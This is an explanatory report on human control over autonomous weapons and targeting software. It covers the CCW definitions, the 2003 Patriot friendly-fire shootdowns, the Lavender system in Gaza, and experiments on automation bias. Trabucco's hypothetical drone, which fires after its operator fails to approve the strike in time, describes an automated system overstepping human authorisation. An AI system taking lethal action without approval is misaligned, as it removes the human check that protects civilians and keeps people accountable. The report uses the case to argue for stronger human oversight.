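# Human Control Built into Autonomous Weapons, and Ethical Principles to Govern It

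## Autonomous weapons and the terms of human control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as shooting down incoming missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of international humanitarian law (the laws of war), reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that militaries already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often with a person supervising. The ICRC warns that limits on where militaries use these weapons, and against what, are loosening.

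Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Horowitz and Scharre (2015) observed in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that militaries generally have no interest in weapons they cannot control. The disagreement is over what control consists of, who has to exercise it and when, and how far engineers can build it into the weapon beforehand.

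### The critical functions

A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Specialists call these two tasks the critical functions. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks each target and orders each shot.

Three ways of dealing with a mouse in a kitchen show how autonomous weapons differ from remotely controlled drones and decision-support software. Someone who chases the mouse with a broom chooses the target and the moment of the blow, as the pilot of an armed drone does from much farther away. Decision-support software is like a camera that alerts a person's phone to a shape behind the fridge that is probably a mouse, leaving the person to decide and strike. An autonomous weapon is like a mousetrap. The householder chooses the trap, the place and the night, then goes to bed, and the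 trap closes on whatever presses the plate, whether that is a mouse or a neighbour's hamster. The ICRC (2026) similarly says that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

Autonomous weapons differ from both decision-support tools and ordinary guided weapons because they select targets themselves. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that decision-support tools inform a human choice of target, while an ordinary guided weapon strikes a target that a person has already chosen.

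Decision-support systems can heavily influence an attack even though a person formally decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data, pick out tanks or soldiers in sensor feeds, and rank possible courses of action for a commander. The commander may accept that ranking without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias, which Wood and colleagues list among the common objections. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists these systems separately from autonomous weapons, though the laws of war apply to the use of both.

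### A disputed definition

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and the wording determines which weapons are covered. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) contrasts a broad "standard" view with narrower "demanding" ones. The US Department of Defense takes the broad view that a weapon qualifies if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction".

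The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area, listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives on a match. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under the old British one, because matching signals against a list involves no understanding of anyone's intent. The ministry could therefore declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It has since softened its definition. The broad view also has problems, since it includes landmines and, as Lundgren and Wood point out, arguably a chatbot that chooses people online and sends them propaganda.

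On 4 September 2026, an expert group of CCW states reached a partial settlement by adopting a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, gives the text, which covers weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and without intervention by a human operating the system. The group's chair called this a "working characterization" and, according to an automatic UN transcript of the session, stressed that it depends on a system's capability rather than its designer's purpose. The chair also said that the description excludes a weapon that attacks a particular enemy formation personnel have picked out themselves, but includes a system that determines which targets to attack within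 a class named by personnel.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft wording workable and principled, but others think parts of it may be too broad. Sari doubts that "operating together" is precise enough, because in a network of sensors and launchers, equipment that merely might feed data to a weapon could count as part of it. Lundgren and Wood object that almost any interceptor is "capable of" killing, if only because debris falls on inhabited areas. The wording is also not yet binding. A CCW review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

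### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels are most common in discussions of human control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches the weapon and can stop an attack. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene. A weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous by the American definition because it picks its own targets, even though a person can override it.

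Labels such as "in the loop" describe a person's place in the procedure but not what that person understands or could change. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, illustrates this with a hypothetical case written for the Modern War Institute. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the drone fires anyway, and six noncombatants die. A human seemed to be in the loop because the drone requested permission, but in effect the operator only had fourteen seconds to veto the strike.

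Even a rule that someone must approve each strike does little to guarantee human control. Article 36 (2015), a British organisation concerned with the control of weapons, insisted in a briefing that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. Trabucco adds that operators may respond differently to a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance that it is not, although the two are equivalent. Operators also tire, lose attention during long quiet watches, and fall behind when monitoring several machines.

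Speed and dependence on machines do not by themselves rule out meaningful control, however. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and processors, and computers guide the missile, but Horowitz and Scharre still regard this as meaningful control. The pilot and the button-presser are both in the loop, but they differ in whether they have enough information and training to make the decision their own.

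### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three legal duties govern every attack, whatever the weapon.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to purely civilian use. An attacker may strike the bus only while it is carrying troops, but it looks the same to a sensor throughout.

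Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. Destroying one parked supply truck would not justify bringing down the occupied apartment block beside it. In harder cases, no formula determines when harm becomes excessive, and Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) treated this as a matter of moral judgement. British military doctrine of 2011 had said that a machine would find the ambiguities of distinction and proportionality difficult to "solve", but had expected good enough artificial intelligence in less than fifteen years. Article 36 objected to the idea that the rules have such solutions at all. Fifteen years after the doctrine, Sari reports wide agreement that proportionality judgements are beyond current systems.

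Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, including checking the target and choosing the means and timing of the strike. A commander who can destroy a bridge equally well at four in the morning or at rush hour should choose the early morning. The attacker must check the particular object under attack. Sari observes that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets is no use if the sensor has detected an ice-cream van.

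### Rival standards of human involvement

Article 36's 2013 paper also introduced "meaningful human control", the best-known phrase in the debate. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 asked it to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, with human involvement that is informed and effective, not merely formal. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person would have to start the attack by a positive act, and the people responsible would have to answer for the outcome. Setting the parameters of a mission would not be enough. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement", which lets the human role vary with the weapon and the situation.

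The British phrase came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans were to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Horowitz and Scharre found that some advocates want a design principle that helps weapons comply with existing law, while others want a new legal requirement that would rule out even an autonomous weapon able to obey every existing rule. Philosophers have since tried to state exact conditions for control.

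Trabucco is unconvinced by Article 36's three requirements. She argues that the law already obliges attackers to gather information, that requiring a positive act for each attack gives up the advantage of autonomy, and that accountability comes too late to affect how the system behaves. Her second objection mostly restates the disagreement, since Article 36 was willing to give up that advantage. Her third seems too hasty, because planners who expect to be held accountable for a strike have a reason to choose the weapon and the place more carefully.

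Some designers of military systems have also looked to the four principles of biomedical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy (respecting a person's own choices) and justice (treating people fairly).

### One attack in seven stages

Trabucco's main proposal is to look for control across a weapon's whole life instead of only at the moment of firing. For the Harpy, for example, the stages are design, testing, authorisation, activation, target selection, strike and review, and people have different powers at each one.

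People have the most control at the *design* stage. They decide that active hostile radars are military objectives, assemble the library of signals and set how confident a match must be. They also decide what the weapon does when circumstances change. The Harpy, for example, breaks off if the radar stops emitting. In Trabucco's drone story, somebody at this stage must have allowed the weapon to fire even if a request went unanswered.

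*Testing* shows whether the machine does what its designers expect. The ICRC wants tests in realistic and varied surroundings, and the treaty rule known as Article 36 requires states to review whether a new weapon is lawful. At this stage, people can still reject the weapon or restrict its use. Lundgren and Wood think a system that can keep learning in the field almost certainly could not pass, because its behaviour might no longer match what the testers saw.

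*Authorisation* belongs to commanders and planners, who decide whether to use a weapon in a particular place. Using it on open sea or in empty desert poses much less risk to civilians than using it in a city. Planners can also limit the types of target, the area and the duration. Trabucco considers this the neglected stage, though refusing authorisation prevents errors that an operator would later have only seconds to catch.

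*Activation* is the operator's act of launching the weapon or switching it on. A crew can send a Harpy into an area without knowing beforehand where any radar is. For some weapons already in service, such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns, the case for lawful use depends on this stage because, as Article 36 noted, the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where and how long the weapon runs.

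During *target selection* the Harpy gathers signals, compares them with the library and selects one emitter. People defined the category beforehand, but nobody has examined this particular object. Lawyers disagree about what this implies. The ICRC's position, as Sari describes it, is that humans must make the legal judgements, so users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can verify a target the weapon has not yet found, so some checking has to happen after activation. He sees three ways to arrange it. The weapon can return the decision to an operator, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, which present systems cannot do where proportionality is at stake. Or its designers can program it to disengage whenever an attack would raise questions it cannot handle, which makes it less useful. His objection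 weakens the ICRC's reasoning more than it weakens the strict limits on target, place and time that the ICRC derives from it, because a narrower mission leaves less for the machine to get wrong.

The *strike* leaves the least room for human control. An operator can call it off only if the communications link works, the display shows enough to reveal a mistake, and at least a few seconds remain to act. Otherwise, the only safeguards are those the designers built in, such as the Harpy's rule about silent radars.

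In the *review*, investigators compare what the weapon hit with what its users intended and establish who was responsible. Engineers can then correct the signal library, and commanders can change their orders before the next launch. All of this depends on records. The draft UN text called for the critical functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. If a weapon does not record why it accepted a match, engineers have very little information about what to correct.

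## Patriot air defence in 2003: supervision that did not amount to control

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. The Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system whose computers can carry out most of an attack by themselves. Soldiers were at the controls both times and had the power to stop the attack.

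### How a Patriot battery works

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van in which two people run the air battle. The radar follows each object it detects as a "track", and software classifies the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else, largely by how it flies. As a further check, called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A missing reply counts towards a hostile classification, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also fail to reply.

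In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot (a human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). Operators can bring in outside information about who is flying where, and can abort a missile in flight, but they see objects only as symbols on a screen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automatic mode gives them few opportunities to influence how the computer reaches its decisions.

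Engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was very pleased with the results. Congressional auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

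In 2003 Patriot batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, noted that they had no assigned role against aircraft. But the batteries could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2.48 am local time, the second of a pair of Tornados was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew, watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the jet's descent matched them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the missile killed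 both airmen instantly.

The British board of inquiry put the time for the decision at about one minute (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds, while an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to impact. These may be different intervals. The British board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably the most reliable.

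The crew could check little in that minute. Coalition aircraft used two IFF codes, one encrypted and one not. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, and the battery did not have the unencrypted codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture. The Cove points out that, with it, they might have noticed that the aircraft they took for a missile was flying with another Tornado whose IFF was working.

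The crew could have waited, and the Ministry of Defence board thought that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Scharre (2016) notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that this battery was in semi-automatic mode, so it fired only after a person approved the shot.

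### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

Ten days later a battery near Karbala, in central Iraq, reported an incoming ballistic missile. Seconds afterwards another battery, closer to the front, also reported one and concluded that the missile was aimed at it and the troops it was protecting. Each report made operators at the two batteries and the command centre more confident in the other reports, according to the US Central Command summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). None of them had independent evidence that the missile existed.

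The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying a launcher removed the last barrier to firing, and a battery launched. The director either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. Lieutenant Nathan White saw the missiles rise and tried to evade them, but they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds.

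The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. NBC News quotes the same summary, in wording closer to Hawley's account, as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", in breach of procedure, and that two missiles launched.

It is less clear what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and thinks the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, locked on to an F/A-18 that happened to be nearby. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a missile-defence specialist at MIT, showed how two similar radars following one aircraft could generate a ghost missile. If that happened here, the jet itself was the source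 of the false track, which would partly reconcile the two accounts.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this criticism relied on hindsight, and Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two engagements out of eleven

Of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. An engagement is an attack on one target, however many interceptors are fired, so sources that count interceptors give different numbers. NBC News cites a White House official's total of 22 Patriots fired. If that total is complete, three of the 22, or about 14 per cent, were fired at friendly aircraft, one at the Tornado and two at the F/A-18. Counts of Iraqi missiles also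 differ, because some were never engaged. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that the batteries did not fire at six others because of where they were going to land.

The same two errors were rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 batteries, and the Defense Science Board put the possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the millions. A pilot's risk of being attacked by a Patriot was roughly one in 20,000 per sortie. For an operator deciding whether to believe a hostile symbol, though, the more useful number is the 18 per cent of Patriot targets that were friendly. Friendly sorties outnumbered the ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even software that misread one sortie in 10,000 would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real attacks.

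### What Hawley's team found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question did not surprise Hawley, who had warned of this kind of accident in a 1992 paper.

His team's explanation begins with supervisory control, in which an operator stops doing a task and watches a machine do it, stepping in when something goes wrong. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, identify two common problems with this. Operators lose practice, and they lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. An operator who looks up when a symbol appears has to work out from scratch whether it is the Tornado coming home,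 whereas one who had spent the night directing aircraft by hand would already have a fair idea.

The team blamed the Patriot's developers for what it called undisciplined automation. The developers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks. The developers assumed that operators would catch the mistakes but, as Hawley recounts, never tested that assumption. The people who designed the training did not hear about the problem.

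Training consisted largely of drills in fixed sequences, and the Army certified crews once they could perform these well. This left crews poorly prepared for a wrong symbol on the display. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. These practices encouraged automation bias, which researchers have since studied in experiments on other kinds of machine advice.

Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for systems between manual control and fully reliable automation. Their software still needs human help at critical moments, but it works well enough the rest of the time that its supervisors are badly placed to help. He argues that an inadequately trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice. US rules had for years required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and in Hawley's experience officials were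 satisfied if anyone at all was at the console. Article 36's objection to merely formal control applies to that attitude.

### What the Army changed

Hawley's team made two main recommendations. The Army should redesign the automation so that soldiers, not software, make the final decision to fire, and it should develop crews with much greater expertise. The team chose the word "expertise" because it wanted people who could think critically about an unfamiliar situation, which takes years of practice and mentoring.

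The Army did more about the equipment. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes an added setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement. This gave commanders a dedicated setting for what they had tried to do with standby in 2003, and it avoided the problem the tactical director had run into. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) also listed satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software that better distinguished between objects. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question a classification.

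Training and staffing proved harder to change than equipment. Training did not become substantially longer, and soldiers kept rotating out of their posts before they had mastered them. During a later field test of new software, Hawley saw friendly-fire incidents like those of the war happen "all-too-frequently", and in 2017 he reported that they still occurred when tests departed from the script. By then he doubted whether anyone could reliably supervise a complex automated system. That doubt conflicts with his second recommendation, because more expertise will help only so far if even good crews make poor supervisors. In that case, it is safer to limit what the weapon can do without human approval.

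### Crew, equipment or command

Many of the failures behind the Tornado's loss had nothing to do with the Patriot crew's judgement. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command pointed to the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed procedure. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the missing radio equipment and the route the aircraft had to fly. It concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would by itself have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board said this IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

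A more sceptical operator might have held fire that night, but would have had almost no way to confirm the suspicion and would have risked the battery by acting on it. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado case, McCarthy (2013) views operator error as a product of people's working environment. The human decisions that mattered most came earlier, when people chose the criteria, wrote the rules of engagement and put a battery into service without its radios. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies. Tightening the rules of engagement would have required no new technology.

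The F/A-18 case is a clearer failure of human control. The incident began with bad sensor data, but the tactical director had authority over the launchers, and his order had an effect he did not intend. Better IFF would not have shown him which mode his batteries were in.

Scharre nevertheless credits the crews with preventing something worse. He argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the Tornado mistake until it ran out of missiles, whereas people noticed that something was wrong and stopped. Repetition was a real danger, since the day after the Tornado's loss a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. But supervision at the console did not prevent the F/A-18's loss, and people higher in the chain of command did much of the stopping.

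### The argument from speed

The best argument for automatic fire, which Hawley accepts, is that ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for anything else. A person cannot work through the calculations for an intercept in the time available, and a crew facing many missiles at once could fail simply because it insisted on approving each shot. US policy makes an exception for supervised defences against such attacks. The nine ballistic missiles of 2003 came over about a month, but recent attacks have been far heavier. In TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1400 Iranian Missiles and Drones*, a senior Army officer counts 125 ballistic missiles engaged during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, and more than 1,200 missiles and drones during the later Operation Epic Fury.

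The argument does not apply to every target a Patriot can engage. Hawley's early studies had supported not using automatic mode against ordinary aircraft, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had perhaps a minute to decide, enough to consult headquarters if the links had been working. A battery could in principle fire automatically at ballistic missiles and leave slower or more ambiguous tracks to people, but the software would still have to tell the two apart, which it failed to do in 2003.

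Taking the decision to fire away from the battery also has a drawback. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get that authorisation. The rule effectively took the Patriots out of the war, and he thinks it was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

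## Lavender in Gaza and experiments on deference to machine advice

In Gaza, software called Lavender reportedly picked out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for the Israeli military. Officers had to approve the strikes, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each name, even though the officers were not under attack from an incoming missile, as the Patriot crews believed they were. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on whether human approval works as a check when a machine has already made a recommendation.

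### What the officers described

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Progressive Hub, his sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI to generate targets.

By their account, engineers gave Lavender data on people the military already believed to be militants, and it learned which characteristics they tended to share. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for those characteristics, and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of such characteristics include being in a WhatsApp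 group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, though many other people also do these things.

People become targets when their score passes a cut-off that someone has chosen, and a lower cut-off brings in more names and more mistakes. *‘Lavender’* reports that in the first weeks of the war the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, including low-ranking ones. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. In a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), one officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The reasoning was that the groups' military wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

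Abraham's sources put the error rate at about 10 per cent, based on a manual check of a sample. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed by mistake. Checking that each target was male would not have caught any of the men among them. At 20 seconds per target, one person could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours.

The officers told Abraham that the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. For junior militants, NZ Herald cites similar figures of about 15 from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, and 20 from The New York Times. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told NZ Herald that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant.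 People set these limits, and even a flawless Lavender would not have changed them. Software helped estimate how many civilians a strike would kill by analysing drone footage and counting phones in the area. According to Democracy Now!, another system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the military could strike them at home at night with their families.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. In a statement quoted by Today in the Markets, it described the system as a database that analysts use to verify targets already identified, and said its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike's expected military advantage and civilian harm. The denial contradicts the officers' account of what Lavender did, but the point about procedures is easier to reconcile with that account, since the officers were describing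 how people worked in practice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. That would move much of the responsibility from the approver to whoever set the required confidence level.

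### Why approval matters in decision support

Lavender cannot attack anything, so it is a decision-support system and falls outside the CCW experts' description of autonomous weapons. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* reports that some scholars classify the Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, the same way because commanders make the final decision. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE describes leaving the final decision to commanders as a founding principle of Israeli operations, though it also lists automation bias among the technical challenges.

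A rule that a person must approve each attack protects civilians only if that person refuses the right ones. If officers approve nearly every man on a machine's list, the machine is in effect selecting the targets and the officers are only adding a delay. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) therefore recommends treating human judgement as a problem shared by decision support systems and weapons.

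More recent fighting has made the problem harder. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, to give commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Earlier, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had taken more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Faris (2026), in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, reports that Israel's ability to generate targets by machine is documented, while Iran's remains undetermined. She argues that control depends less on how sophisticated the algorithm is than on how many options it produces in the time people have to question them.

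Even an approver with plenty of time may not be able to question much of a machine's advice. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a commander asking a language-model agent which of several trucks holds a hostage. The agent selects which sensors to use, detects a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing on three cameras, and picks a truck. The commander can accept or reject the answer, but the agent has already selected what counted as evidence. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data for lethal decisions under present or foreseeable conditions.

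### Two experiments with members of the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

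Participants changed 23 per cent of the answers on which they received advice. They followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested AI, but were more willing to follow the AI when testing was unfinished. The chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but not enough to know where it fails.

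However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and these figures combine good advice with bad. Participants also averaged just 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had a robot give random advice, so that it could not be better informed than the participants. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether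 to fire a missile. Before the mission, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, according to UC Merced's *Study*.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. In those rounds, their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent online, which is worse than chance. A humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that displayed its answer as text. Participants who kept their first answer had been more confident in it, and participants were less willing to abandon a first judgement that the target was civilian.

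These are large effects, although the task strongly favoured deference. Participants were trying to recall something they had seen for a fraction of a second, and nobody told them afterwards whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military identification, and their participants needed no relevant expertise. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so part of the effect may be ordinary willingness to listen to a partner who disagrees.

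### Soldiers and cadets

Studies from 2025 and 2026 generally find less deference among military personnel. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier public sample. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds counted, against 9.0 per cent for the public group, but those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

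Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine even when it deserves trust. The figure is probably misleading. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and with AI advice in four out of nine rounds, that would produce about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which a cadet was right and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change.

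The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice looks sounder, though its cause is unclear. West Point trains cadets to use AI, but they were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against the public's 52 per cent. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap in following wrong advice. But the public took the survey three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

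In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system, tested it on 2,015 Israeli personnel, and found the reverse of automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if many civilians were likely to die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias but warns against relying too heavily on one study. Approving fewer machine recommendations than human ones also doesn't show that participants could spot the wrong ones. A commenter on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether soldiers behave in a study as they would in a war.

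In an Australian study, machine advice made little difference to decisions, whether it was right or wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed 54 officer cadets videos of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and asked them whether to shoot. Some videos carried correct AI labels, some incorrect labels and some none. The labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for labels to matter, so they blurred the videos and tested another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. With 27 people, though, the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

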